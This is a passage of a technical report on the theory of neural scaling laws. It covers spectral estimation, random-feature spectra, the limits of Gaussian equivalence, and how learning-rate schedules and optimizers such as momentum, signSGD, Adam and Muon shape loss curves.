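All these eigenvalues come from a sample covariance, whose eigenvalues differ systematically from the true ones. The fixed-point equation from the earlier sections predicts the difference, with the number of samples P in place of the width. For exact power-law data with very many dimensions, the ratio of the sample eigenvalue to the true eigenvalue of the same rank is:

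| Rank | 2α = 2 | 2α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P/100 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| P/10 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| P/4 | 0.99 | 2.05 |
| P/2 | 0.94 | 2.97 |

When the true spectrum decays slowly, the sample eigenvalues give a biased estimate of its exponent. For 2α = 1.2, the true eigenvalues beyond rank P add up to about 5P^(-0.2). A sample of size P can't resolve those directions, so their variance spreads over the P sample directions and adds about 5P^(-1.2) to each, which is five times the true eigenvalue at rank P. On log-log axes, a line through the sample eigenvalues at ranks P/100 and P/4 therefore has a slope of about −1.0 instead of the true −1.2.

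Karimian and colleagues never fit the spectrum beyond the eigenvalue whose rank is a quarter of the sample size. This limit is sensible for image patches, because their dimension is limited and their spectrum falls steeply at the end. It is too high for the features of a wide network, whose spectrum may decay slowly and have almost no steep drop at the end.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, studied ResNet-34, an image classifier, using the gradient of its output with respect to every weight as the feature vector. The network would use these features in the lazy regime. On CIFAR-100, the sample eigenvalues kept shifting as the sample grew, and the slope of the spectrum at any one sample size was a poor guide to the true slope. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports a spectral slope of −1.6 in brain responses to photographs, consistent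 across people, and also reports that the number depends on the estimator.

Wei and colleagues propose estimators that avoid the slow convergence. We can also get one from the earlier formula for m in terms of the eigenvalues μ_i of the random matrix. At zero ridge, and with fewer samples than dimensions, it makes the effective ridge the harmonic mean of the nonzero sample eigenvalues:

κ ≈ P / Σ_i (1/μ_i)

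Since κ is of order P^(-2α), we can find the exponent by computing this mean at several sample sizes and fitting how it declines as P grows. This avoids fitting the distorted tail. For 2α = 1.2, κ should fall by a factor of about 2.3 each time P doubles. The smallest eigenvalues dominate the mean, so it must be computed with high numerical precision.

### What a random layer does to the spectrum

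Even if the raw inputs follow a power law, a network's last layer receives features that have passed through several matrices and nonlinear functions. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* proves that one random layer keeps the exponent, up to logarithms. The theorem is about the features f(Wᵀx), and it assumes that:

- the inputs are Gaussian with eigenvalues of order j^(-2α), where 2α > 1
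- the entries of W are independent Gaussians
- f is a polynomial of some degree p
- v is at least d if p = 1, and at least d^(1/p+ε) for some ε > 0 if p ≥ 2

For large d and with high probability, the j-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance is then of order

(log^(p−1)(j+1) / j)^(2α)

for all j up to about d/log^(p+1)(d). The remaining eigenvalues are of order j^(-2α), up to further powers of logarithms.

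The logarithm comes from counting how many products of inputs have at least a given variance. A polynomial of degree 2 turns the inputs into products such as x_i x_k, which have variance (ik)^(-2α). There are 236 pairs i < k with ik at most 100, so the eigenvalue at rank 236 is about 100^(-2α). For 2α = 1.31, this is about three times the value 236^(-2α) that a pure power law would give. In general, about X log^(p−1)(X) products of p indices are at most X, and inverting this relation gives the formula. Counting also explains the condition on v, since p-fold products of v inputs give about v^p directions and the layer needs at least d of them.

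For inputs with 2α = 1.31 and quadratic or cubic activations, the exact feature spectrum has a fitted slope between −1.06 and −1.17 over ranks 11 to 200, because a logarithmic factor that is negligible in theory still changes the measured slope. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but simulated ReLU layers also roughly keep the decay. If 2α < 1, the computed spectrum of a cubic or quartic layer has steps, with the low-degree products first and a drop before the next group.

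Wortsman and Loureiro (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data* for kernels that are powers of the inner product ⟨x, x′⟩. Such a kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide layer, and for 2α > 1 its eigenvalues decay with the same exponent as the data spectrum, again up to logarithms.

The theorem does not cover networks with several layers, so *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* measured their spectra. It passed the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through three kinds of network and fitted the slope of the covariance spectrum at every layer over ranks 11 to 200. The fit skips the first ten ranks because in a trained network they mostly encode the ten classes. The slope for the raw images is −1.35.

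| Network | Random weights | Trained, flattest layer | Trained, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 ReLU layers | −0.95 (last layer) | −0.89 | −1.53 |
| Convolutional | −1.05 (last layer) | −0.56 | −1.46 |
| ResNet-20 | −1.13 to −1.34 (all layers) | −0.33 | −1.40 |

Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law in this window, but the exponent changed between layers. Each random fully connected layer flattens the slope a little, and with LayerNorm, a common rescaling step, the slope reaches −0.70 after four layers. Slopes flatter than −1 lie below the theory's high-dimensional line, where the stable learning rate shrinks as size grows.

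Logarithms can't explain the drift in the spectrum from the input to the trained last layers. The paper points out that this drift is no larger than the change that logarithms cause in a single layer, and the sizes are similar, but logarithms flatten the spectrum, while training made the last layer's steeper. The theorem covers only random weights, so it doesn't describe how training reshapes spectra. A forecast should therefore use the measured spectrum of the features that the trained weights act on, not that of the raw data.

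### Why Gaussian formulas can describe non-Gaussian features

*On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* shows that the brightness values and gradients of photographs are clearly not Gaussian. A Gaussian formula can still predict the loss because of where the distribution enters the calculation.

For fixed weights θ and features φ, the test loss E[(⟨θ, φ⟩ − y)²] depends only on the second moments of the features and the target, which are the averages of their products. Higher moments can therefore affect the loss only through the weights that training finds. In the derivation that removes one column, the distribution of the random vector y entered through yᵀQy. We replaced yᵀQy by its average, which depends only on the covariance. If many directions contribute to yᵀQy, its fluctuations are small whatever the shape of the distribution, and higher moments do not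 affect the result at leading order.

Inputs with the same covariance as Gaussian ones can give a different loss. Suppose each Gaussian input is multiplied by a random factor s that is 0 or √2 with equal probability. The average of s² is 1, so the covariance is unchanged. But half the inputs are zero, so a model trained to completion on P noise-free examples learns only as much as it would from P/2 Gaussian ones. For α = 1 and β = 0.25, where the loss falls as P^(-1.5), the loss is about 2.8 times the Gaussian prediction. Averaging over directions doesn't remove the effect of s, because s multiplies all of them at once. One-pass SGD also depends on fourth moments through its sampling noise. Here that noise doubles, and for a single direction and batch size 1 the largest stable learning rate falls by half.

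Real image data seem closer to the benign case. Levi and Oz compared the spacings between neighboring eigenvalues in image covariances and in Gaussian random matrices. The ratio of the smaller to the larger of two adjacent spacings averages 0.54 in the Gaussian ensemble and 0.39 for independent eigenvalues, and the images matched the Gaussian ensemble. Gaussian data with a simple correlation between features also reproduced the bulk of the spectrum. Both comparisons use only eigenvalues, though, and the loss also depends on the target.

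Wei and colleagues tested the loss itself. They fitted ridge regression on the gradient features of ResNets with 18 to 101 layers, both randomly initialized and pretrained on ImageNet, for five image-classification data sets. Then they estimated the test loss from the training data by generalized cross-validation, a method from 1978:

test loss ≈ training loss / m², with m = (1/P) Σ_i λ/(μ_i + λ)

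where λ is the ridge and μ_i are the sample eigenvalues. This is the earlier relation between training and test loss, applied to the end of training. The estimate was accurate over a wide range of sample sizes and ridges, including cases where the training loss was far below the test loss. The features were also good ones. On CIFAR-10, regression on the pretrained features misclassified 6.7 percent of test images, compared with 4.3 percent for training the whole network further.

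This is good evidence for the random-matrix part of the theory, although it comes from image classifiers from 2022. It doesn't test whether we can forecast a loss curve, because the formula needs the training loss at the sample size we want to predict.

The pretrained features had a slower eigenvalue decay than the random ones but generalized better, because more of the target's energy lay in the leading directions. A forecast from α alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order. The norm of the fitted weight vector also grew faster than the square root of the number of examples. In this report's notation, the squared norm grows as P^(1−2β) for clean labels, so this growth suggests β < 0. If β is also negative for the features of other networks, their tasks belong to Phase I, where distortion and SGD noise don't affect the compute-optimal exponents.

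### Predicting a learning curve from raw data

A real forecast has to start from the data set. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, did this for kernel regression, which corresponds to training an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime. They considered kernels that don't change when the data are rotated, which include those of infinitely wide fully connected networks. The difficulty is that the theory needs the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of the kernel, and people usually get these by diagonalizing a huge matrix. Their method replaces that step with a formula:

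1. Compute the covariance of the raw inputs and its eigenvalues γ_i. Rescale the coordinate along each principal direction to variance 1, and call it z_i.
2. For inputs of typical length, write the kernel as a power series Σ_ℓ c_ℓ ⟨x, x′⟩^ℓ/ℓ!.
3. As eigenfunctions, take products of Hermite polynomials in the z_i. These are 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2 and so on, and they are uncorrelated for Gaussian data. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is c_ℓ times the γ_i involved, each raised to its degree.
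4. Evaluate these polynomials on labeled examples, starting with the lowest degree, and subtract from each one its overlap with the earlier ones. The average products with the labels are the target coefficients.
5. Insert the eigenvalues and coefficients into the known formula for the test loss of kernel ridge regression.

For example, suppose the covariance eigenvalues are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 and the kernel is a Gaussian of squared width 10. Up to a common factor, the linear functions of the first four coordinates have eigenvalues 0.1, 0.025, 0.011 and 0.006, and the quadratic function of the first coordinate has eigenvalue 0.01. The kernel therefore learns this quadratic function after the third linear function and before the fourth.

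The subtraction in step 4 corrects for data that aren't quite Gaussian. With such data, the polynomials overlap, so simple averages would count the same part of the target more than once.

Karkada and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-5m (a much larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. The targets included single polynomials, random functions and the real labels reduced to two classes. In their plots, the measured test errors lie close to the predicted curves across sample sizes. For single polynomials, the method also predicts how many examples are needed to reduce the mean squared error to 0.5, including the constant factor, which can't be determined from an exponent alone.

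They prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, including a very wide Gaussian kernel, and they identify three ways in which it fails in practice:

- **The kernel is too narrow.** The eigenvalues of successive degrees must fall quickly, and for a narrow kernel they don't.
- **The inputs vary too much in length.** This affects kernels that aren't smooth, such as the Laplace kernel and the one for ReLU networks, because the power series holds only for inputs of similar length. The Gaussian kernel is immune.
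- **The data are too simple.** Agreement got worse from CIFAR to SVHN to handwritten digits to tables of measurements, because the coordinates of simpler data are further from Gaussian.

Encouragingly, the complex data sets are the easier ones. But the method uses a Gaussian approximation twice. The inputs have to be nearly Gaussian for step 3, and the kernel's features have to act like Gaussian ones for step 5. The second condition doesn't follow from the first, since a feature such as z² − 1 is far from Gaussian even when z is exactly Gaussian.

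### When Gaussian equivalence fails

Gaussian equivalence replaces the features and the target with jointly Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. For random features σ(Wᵀx) on Gaussian inputs, proofs cover the case where the sample size P and the width d grow in proportion to the input dimension v. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where P and d grow as v² instead.

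They compared two targets that have the same Gaussian equivalent. One is a polynomial of a single projection ⟨u, x⟩, and the other is a polynomial of the same degree with random coefficients on all the products of inputs. The Gaussian predictions were right for the random polynomial. For the single-projection target, they were right only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared errors. Using the hinge loss in training or the misclassification rate in testing, for example, made the prediction wrong.

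The shape of the model's predictions depends on the target. With about v² examples, the model can begin to learn quadratic functions. If the target is spread over many products, the prediction is a sum of many small terms and is close to Gaussian. If the target is (G² − 1)/√2 for a single Gaussian projection G, the prediction contains a multiple of this one variable. The variable has mean 0 and variance 1, but it is negative 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. A classifier that always answers "negative" would therefore be wrong 32 percent of the time instead of 50. The squared error doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the mean and the variance.

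Wen and colleagues repair the theory by keeping the projection ⟨u, x⟩ and replacing only the remaining randomness with Gaussian variables. In this conditional Gaussian model, the features explicitly include the linear and quadratic functions of the projection. They prove that this model gives the correct training and test errors for a broad class of losses and targets when P and d grow as v², and simulations with only 50 input dimensions agree with it. Using the model requires the special directions, which we would have to find first for a real task.

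This failure doesn't affect the formulas in the earlier sections, because they all use squared error. It matters when applying them to language models, which train on cross-entropy and whose targets may well depend strongly on a few directions.

### Why strong leading directions keep fluctuating

The inputs in that analysis have equal variance in every direction. With a power-law spectrum, the leading directions can keep an input's squared length fluctuating however many dimensions we add, as in the earlier example with eigenvalues j^(-2). To compare other exponents, we can use the effective dimension

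(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²

which equals v if all eigenvalues are the same. For Gaussian inputs, the variance of the squared length, relative to its squared mean, is 2 divided by this number. For eigenvalues j^(-2α) it has the following values:

| 2α | Effective dimension, v = 10,000 | Effective dimension, v = 1,000,000 | Spread of squared length, v = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8,300 | 820,000 | 0.2% |
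| 0.8 | 320 | 2,400 | 3% |
| 1.35 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 46% |

At the slope measured for CIFAR-10, a hundredfold increase in dimension has almost no effect on how much the inputs' lengths vary. Wortsman and Loureiro's theorem on the test loss of kernel regression stops at 2α = 1 because its proof needs the diagonal entries of the kernel matrix, which depend on those lengths, to settle near a common value. Below 2α = 1, under the theorem, the kernel learns the polynomials whose eigenvalues are large compared with one over the number of examples, and the rest act as an extra ridge.

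Power-law data then help if the target depends on the leading directions. Learning a quadratic function of the first coordinate takes about v^(2−4α) examples, compared with v² for equal eigenvalues. For v = 10,000 and 2α = 0.5, that is about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million. The power law does not help with a quadratic function of the last coordinate.

Above the line, the deterministic equivalents still apply because they don't require the inputs' lengths to be nearly constant, but the dimension-free theorems don't cover many nonlinear features. The images measured here mostly have 2α between 1.2 and 1.9, where the proofs are hardest.

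Gaussian equivalence may also fail with fewer examples when the effective dimension is small. For equal eigenvalues, the quadratic regime begins at about v² examples, which would be more than nine million for CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values. If the effective dimension replaces v, the regime begins at fewer than a hundred examples. This estimate is an extrapolation, because neither Wen and colleagues' theorem nor Wortsman and Loureiro's covers this case. It is still a reason to check Gaussian predictions of classification error or cross-entropy directly, even where the same theory predicts the squared error well.

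## Can the theory predict how training schedules and optimizers change the curve?

The formulas so far use a constant learning rate η and batch size B. In practice, most teams lower the learning rate toward the end of training, and the loss then drops noticeably. Many also use optimizers other than plain SGD. The Volterra equation can handle a changing schedule with few modifications, but other optimizers need more new theory.

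### Intrinsic time and the ratio B/η

Let step s use the learning rate η_s and the batch size B_s. The one-step rule still holds, except that the survival factor q_s(μ) now differs between steps. Applying the rule t times gives

R_t = F_t + Σ_{s<t} K_{t,s} (R_s + σ²)

F_t = Σ_i c_i² q_0(μ_i) q_1(μ_i) ⋯ q_{t−1}(μ_i)

K_{t,s} = (η_s²/B_s) Σ_i μ_i² q_{s+1}(μ_i) ⋯ q_{t−1}(μ_i)

where μ_i are the eigenvalues of H and c_i² is the target's energy in each eigendirection. For Gaussian inputs this is still exact.

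When η_s μ is small, q_s(μ) is close to e^(-2η_s μ), so a product of survival factors depends on the learning rates only through their sum, the intrinsic time T_t = Σ_{s<t} η_s. The intrinsic time replaces the training time ηt used earlier in determining how far the cutoff has moved through the spectrum.

The noise that one step adds is proportional to η_s²/B_s, which is η_s times η_s/B_s. The factor η_s is the intrinsic time that the step covers. The noise per unit of intrinsic time is therefore 1/r, where r = B/η. In these variables the equation becomes

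R(T) ≈ F(T) + ∫₀^T k(T − u) (R(u) + σ²)/r(u) du, with k(v) = Σ_i μ_i² e^(-2μ_i v)

For example, ten steps with η = 0.01 and B = 16 cover the same intrinsic time as one step with η = 0.1 and B = 160. Both have r = B/η = 1,600 and use 160 examples, so the predicted loss is the same. In general, the area under r(T) is the number of examples used, because each step adds η · B/η = B to it. Choosing a schedule therefore means deciding how to distribute a fixed number of examples over intrinsic time. Like the continuous-time equations, the approximation gets worse close to the largest stable learning rate.

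Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, solved this equation for power-law data with 2α > 1, up to constant factors. In the notation used here, their result for hard targets (β ≤ 0) is

loss − noise floor ≈ d^(-(2α+2β−1)) + T^(-q_F) + ∫₀^T (1 + T − u)^(-q_K) (u^(-q_F) + σ²)/r(u) du

where q_F = (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α) and q_K = 2 − 1/(2α) are the exponents of the forcing function and the memory kernel, and T and u are at least about 1. Similar formulas hold for easier targets under extra conditions. They call the result a functional scaling law, because the loss depends on the whole function r(u) and not just on a few totals. Their theorem allows non-Gaussian features whose fourth moments are under control. It requires the noise 1/r to stay below a small constant, which keeps the repeated rounds of noise feedback from changing the exponents. In simulations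 averaged over 1,000 runs, the formula followed the loss of SGD under a cosine schedule, a schedule with a late drop and an unusual cyclic one.

### Deriving the best schedule

With noisy labels and a constant learning rate, the loss settles at a level proportional to η/B. Longer runs therefore need a smaller learning rate to keep reducing the loss, but each step then covers less intrinsic time. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) used optimal control theory to find the schedule with the lowest final loss. Their model uses the d strongest input directions instead of random mixtures, so it has no distortion term.

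Fix the batch size B and the number of steps n. Let χ(t) be the intrinsic time that remains after step t, so that χ(n) = 0 and η = −dχ/dt. Noise added at step t has an intrinsic time of χ(t) left in which to decay. Late in training the loss is close to the label noise σ², so the final excess loss is about

χ(0)^(-q_F) + (σ²/B) ∫₀^n η(t)² χ(t)^(-q_K) dt

up to constants. To minimize the integral, substitute y = χ^(1/(4α)). Then

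(dy/dt)² = η² χ^(-q_K) / (4α)²

and the integral is proportional to that of (dy/dt)². Now y has to go from χ(0)^(1/(4α)) to 0 in n steps, and the integral of a squared speed over a fixed distance and time is smallest when the speed is constant. So y falls along a straight line, which gives

χ(t) = χ(0) (1 − t/n)^(4α) and η(t) ∝ (1 − t/n)^(4α−1)

For α = 1, the learning rate falls as the cube of the remaining fraction of the run, so halfway through it is one eighth of its initial value.

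With this schedule, the noise adds about σ² χ(0)^(1/(2α))/(Bn) to the loss, where χ(0)^(1/(2α)) is the number of directions the run learns and Bn is the number of examples. Setting this equal to χ(0)^(-q_F) gives χ(0) ~ n^(α/(α+β)) and a loss of order n^(-(2α+2β−1)/(2α+2β)). These are the same exponents as for the best stopping time on a reused data set with noisy labels.

The solution is valid only for β > 0, which Bordelon and Mori call the easy phase. For β < 0, the hard phase, it would need an intrinsic time that grows faster than n, and the largest stable learning rate does not allow that. The best schedule then keeps the learning rate at its maximum for most of the run and lowers it during a final fraction of order n^(-2|β|/(4α−1)). For α = 1, β = −0.25 and a million steps, that fraction is about a tenth, ignoring constants. This resembles the warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule that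 many language-model teams use.

The exponents of the excess loss in the number of examples, ignoring logarithms, are:

| Schedule | α = 1, β = 0.25 | α = 1, β = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant learning rate | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Best power law, η ∝ t^(-δ) | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Exponential decay | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Constant, then decay (WSD) | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Optimal | 0.60 | 0.25 |

When β = 0.25, training on a hundred times as much data reduces the excess loss by a factor of about 7 with the best constant learning rate and about 16 with a good decaying schedule. Li and colleagues derived the rates for exponential and WSD schedules and found that they differ only by logarithmic factors.

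Bordelon and Mori show that any learning-rate schedule that ends like (1 − t/n)^δ with δ > 2α − 1 reaches the optimal exponent, provided its initial learning rate scales correctly with n. Linear decay to zero is therefore enough for α < 1, and cosine decay to zero is enough for α < 1.5. Power-law schedules in t do worse because they have to work for every possible stopping time. Reaching the better exponent requires knowing the length of the run in advance.

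Changing the batch size along with the learning rate reduces the number of steps but does not improve the exponent in the number of examples, since only r matters. If the learning rate stays at its maximum and the batch grows instead, the easy phase needs about D^(α/(α+β)) steps for D examples. For α = 1, β = 0.25 and a million examples, that is roughly 63,000 steps.

Bordelon and Mori then looked for the two phases in real networks. For a ResNet trained with SGD on CIFAR-5M, the best initial learning rate under a decaying schedule hardly changed with the length of the run, as in the hard phase. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' measurements on image classifiers, which also suggested β < 0. For a transformer with 125 million parameters trained on web text, the best initial rate fell as the run got longer, as in the easy phase. The transformer result is weaker evidence because the team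 trained with Adam, which the theory does not cover.

### When a schedule preserves a power law

Wang and colleagues ask whether a loss that falls as a power law in intrinsic time with clean labels still follows the same law when the labels are noisy and r grows as T^ϑ.

For 2α > 1, the extra loss from label noise has two main parts. Recent steps contribute about 1/r(T), which falls as T^(-ϑ). Early steps added noise when r was still small, and what remains of it falls with the memory kernel, as T^(-q_K). Together they give

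extra loss ~ T^(-min(ϑ, q_K))

For 1/4 < α < 1/2, the kernel decays so slowly that noise from all periods matters. The exponent is then ϑ + q_K − 1 for ϑ < 1, and q_K for ϑ > 1. If the clean loss falls as T^(-q₀), the noisy loss falls with the smaller of the two exponents. There are three outcomes:

- The schedule preserves the power law if the noise exponent is larger than q₀.
- It changes the power law if the noise exponent is positive but smaller than q₀.
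- It destroys the power law if the noise does not decay. This happens at ϑ = 0 for 2α > 1, and at ϑ = 1 − q_K for 1/4 < α < 1/2. With even smaller ϑ, training becomes unstable.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, then q₀ = 0.75 and q_K = 1.5. With these values and a constant ratio, the loss no longer follows a power law. With ϑ = 0.5 it falls as T^(-0.5). With ϑ = 1 it falls as T^(-0.75), as it would with clean labels. Raising ϑ beyond 1.5 lowers the late noise further but doesn't change the exponent, because the remaining noise comes from the early steps. Wang and colleagues call this limit the memory ceiling. A schedule can preserve the clean-label power law only if q₀ < q_K, which for power-law data means β < α.

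A schedule can preserve the law in intrinsic time and still use data inefficiently. With r growing as T^ϑ, the run uses about T^(1+ϑ) examples. In the example, ϑ = 0.75 gives the best return, a loss of D^(-0.43). The best constant rate gives the same exponent, in agreement with Bordelon and Mori's result on power-law schedules.

The theorem can also be inverted for 1/4 < α < 1/2. Below the memory ceiling, the gap between the noisy and clean curves determines how B/η grew, but not η and B separately.

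Wang and colleagues use the two exponents to redraw the phase diagram as the 3+3(+2) map. The 4+3 phases group α and β by which terms limit the loss at the best width for a compute budget. The new map groups them by how the forcing function and the noise decay, before the width is chosen. For α > 1/2, its three regimes are the same as Phases Ia, II and III. For 1/4 < α < 1/2, Phases IVa and IVb merge into one regime, while Phase Ib splits at β = α. The "+2" refers to the two regimes with α < 1/4, where the memory of noise depends on the width.

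### Tests on language models

Wang and colleagues tested these ideas on nanoGPT, a small open-source implementation of a GPT-style transformer, trained with plain SGD. To check first whether r matters at fixed intrinsic time, they trained a 30-million-parameter model for 196,608 steps, then continued from that checkpoint in eleven ways, with ϑ between 0 and 2. At equal intrinsic time, a larger ϑ always gave a lower validation loss, and the improvement shrank at large ϑ, which is consistent with a memory ceiling. However, the comparison favors large ϑ because those runs take more steps. By the schedule's formula, the continuation takes about 14,000 steps for ϑ = 0 and about 1.15 million for ϑ = 2. The experiment used a single random seed.

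A second experiment tested whether η and B matter only through r, using a model with 300 million parameters trained on 6.5 billion tokens. For the last fifth of the run, one version lowered the learning rate and another raised the batch size, so that r followed the same path in both. At one point, ten steps with η = 0.0005 and B = 16 in the first version corresponded to one step with η = 0.005 and B = 160 in the second. The two loss curves looked different when plotted against the step number but nearly coincided when plotted against intrinsic time.

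The third experiment was a forecast. Wang and colleagues took the form of the loss from the theory,

L(T) = L_∞ + A_F (1+T)^(-q_F) + ∫₀^T [A₀ + A₁ (1+u)^(-q_F)]/r(u) · (1 + c(T−u))^(-q_K) du

and fitted its seven parameters to a run with an "8-1-1" schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for 80 percent of training and then lowers it in two stages of 10 percent each. Without changing any parameter, they used the formula to predict the curve for a WSD schedule. The predicted curves track the measured ones closely in their plots. The fitted exponents, and the α and β that they would imply in the PLRF model, are:

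| Training text | q_K | q_F | Implied α | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 1.017 | 0.374 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| FineWeb (web pages) | 0.952 | 0.405 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| peS2o (scientific papers) | 0.995 | 0.365 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| OpenWebText, 300 million parameters | 0.989 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The FineWeb and peS2o models had 124 million parameters.

Wang and colleagues also tested how strongly the forecast depends on the memory exponent q_K. They fixed q_K at a range of values, refitted the other six parameters on the 8-1-1 run and measured the error on the WSD run. The error was smallest near q_K = 1. They divide each error by the smallest one, so the comparison shows which exponent is best but not how large the errors are in units of loss.

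These results are good evidence that the form of the curve carries over from one schedule to another, but they are a limited test of forecasting. The 8-1-1 and WSD runs are identical for the first 80 percent of training and cover a similar range of r, so the formula had to predict only the effect of a different decay in the last fifth. Li and colleagues ran a harder test with their own seven-parameter version. They fitted it to 8-1-1 runs of models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, and it also predicted the curve for a cosine schedule, which differs from 8-1-1 throughout the run. They then used a fitted formula to search for the schedule with the lowest final loss for another 1-billion-parameter model. The schedule they found resembled WSD, but with a final learning rate far below the usual tenth of the peak, and it beat all the standard schedules they tried.

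None of these experiments predicted an exponent from data. The teams fitted q_F and q_K to the loss, and Wang and colleagues say that their fit does not identify an asymptotic exponent. The fitted value is q_K ≈ 1, and their schedule theorem excludes only q_K = 1, because the accumulated memory grows logarithmically there.

The fitted values agree with an independent measurement. For noisy labels, the optimal schedule and small positive β, the theory predicts that the best width scales as f^(1/(1+2α+2β)) and the excess loss as f^(-(2α+2β−1)/(1+2α+2β)) for a compute budget f. With the α and β in the table, the exponents are 0.42 to 0.44 for the width and 0.13 to 0.16 for the loss. The fitted Chinchilla law implies about 0.45 and 0.15. The agreement may be partly luck, since the Chinchilla runs used a different optimizer and their fitted exponents are uncertain. But it is much closer than the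 match between square-root exponents discussed earlier, because it involves how fast the loss falls.

### Momentum

Momentum is the most common addition to SGD. The optimizer keeps a running average y of past gradients and updates the weights using both the new gradient and y. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) analyzed momentum for PLRF with clean labels in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*.

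With ordinary momentum, the contribution of old gradients to y decays at a fixed rate, for example over about ten steps. Late in training, the average gradient hardly changes in ten steps, so y is nearly proportional to it. Momentum then acts like a larger learning rate, and the loss curve has the same exponents as with SGD.

To change the exponents, the memory has to grow during training. Their method, called DANA, averages over a fixed fraction of all past steps. This is also how Nesterov's classical accelerated gradient method works, but with noisy gradients that method diverges, because y accumulates noise along with the signal. DANA therefore multiplies y by a learning rate γ₃ that shrinks as t^(-s). The loss follows the same terms as before, evaluated at a different intrinsic time:

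T(t) = 1 + 2γ₂Bt + (∫₀^t √(γ₃(u)B) du)²

where γ₂ is the ordinary learning rate. The last term grows as t^(2−s), so a smaller s speeds up training. Below s = 1/(2α), however, training eventually diverges. The best choice makes T grow as t^(2−1/(2α)).

For α = 1, T grows as t^1.5, so 10,000 steps accomplish about as much as a million steps of SGD, up to constants. With β = 0.25, the aligned term falls as t^(-1.125) instead of t^(-0.75). For a fixed compute budget f, the best width then scales as f^0.43 instead of f^0.33, and the loss as f^(-0.64) instead of f^(-0.5). The gain disappears at α = 1/2, and it is an open question whether any method can beat SGD's exponents below that value. Ferbach and colleagues proved the scaling laws for the deterministic equivalent of a simplified system of equations, and simulations support both simplifications.

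They also trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, on text. Changing s had much the same effect as in PLRF. Training diverged when s was too small, achieved a better exponent than SGD in a middle range, and matched SGD at s = 1. The best value of s was 0.7.

In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) added the same idea to AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and s = 0.85 scaled best. Unmodified AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and the new method's advantage persisted or grew with model size. A better exponent would make the advantage grow without limit, but a ratio of at most 1.4 could also come from a better constant. Most of the experiments used one small batch size.

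If s = 1/(2α) held for these models, the best values of s would imply α ≈ 0.71 for the LSTMs and α ≈ 0.59 for the transformers. The curves fitted by Wang and colleagues imply α ≈ 0.5, a value at which momentum should not change the exponent. These estimates come from different networks, data and optimizers, so they need not agree, but they show that experiments do not yet measure α consistently. Uncertainty about a text's next token falls as a power law in the text's length, with a known exponent, and the 2026 paper speculates that s may be tied to that exponent instead.

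Label noise limits how much momentum can help. Bordelon and Mori optimized the momentum and learning-rate schedules together on noisy labels, and this improved the exponent only for β < 0. For β > 0, SGD with a good schedule already reaches the best exponent that any method can guarantee for a given number of examples. Their transformer experiments suggested that β > 0. If so, momentum would improve only the constant factor or the part of the curve before label noise dominates.

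### Sign-based methods, Adam and Muon

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. SignSGD is a simpler related method that uses only the sign of each entry. *Exact Risk Curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (2024) derives deterministic equations for signSGD's loss and proves that the loss in real runs approaches their solution as the dimension grows.

A short calculation shows where signSGD can gain. Suppose the input coordinates are independent Gaussians with variances λ_j, and let δ_j be the error in weight j and R the loss, including label noise. SGD changes weight j by an average of ηλ_jδ_j per step. The average sign of the same gradient entry is about

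(2/π) √λ_j δ_j/√R

when that coordinate accounts for little of the loss. SignSGD therefore learns at speeds proportional to √λ_j. If the eigenvalues range from 1 down to one millionth, the speeds range only from 1 down to one thousandth. The paper's simulations with diagonal covariances compare the two methods after 30d steps, where d is the dimension, and measure such a speedup.

The calculation only works if each weight corresponds to one principal direction. In PLRF, W mixes all directions into every feature, so no weight corresponds only to the weak directions, and rescaling individual weights should help little. This is probably why Adam with a cosine schedule appeared to follow the same scaling law as SGD on PLRF in simulations by Ferbach and colleagues. Real networks lie somewhere between these two cases. A deterministic equivalent for Adam would have to describe how the directions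 in the data line up with individual weights, which the eigenvalues alone do not determine.

Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales whole weight matrices, follows a different rule from SGD. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on learning rate η and batch size B using Muon, runs with equal B/η² had the same loss curve, with Σ η² as the intrinsic time. Quadrupling the batch size can therefore replace halving the learning rate for Muon, whereas doubling it is enough for SGD. The researchers found this rule through a short calibration run, and their theory does not explain it.

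### Other explanations for the time exponent

In the spectral theory, a power law in time arises because the model learns strong directions first and weak ones later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, propose a different mechanism based on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

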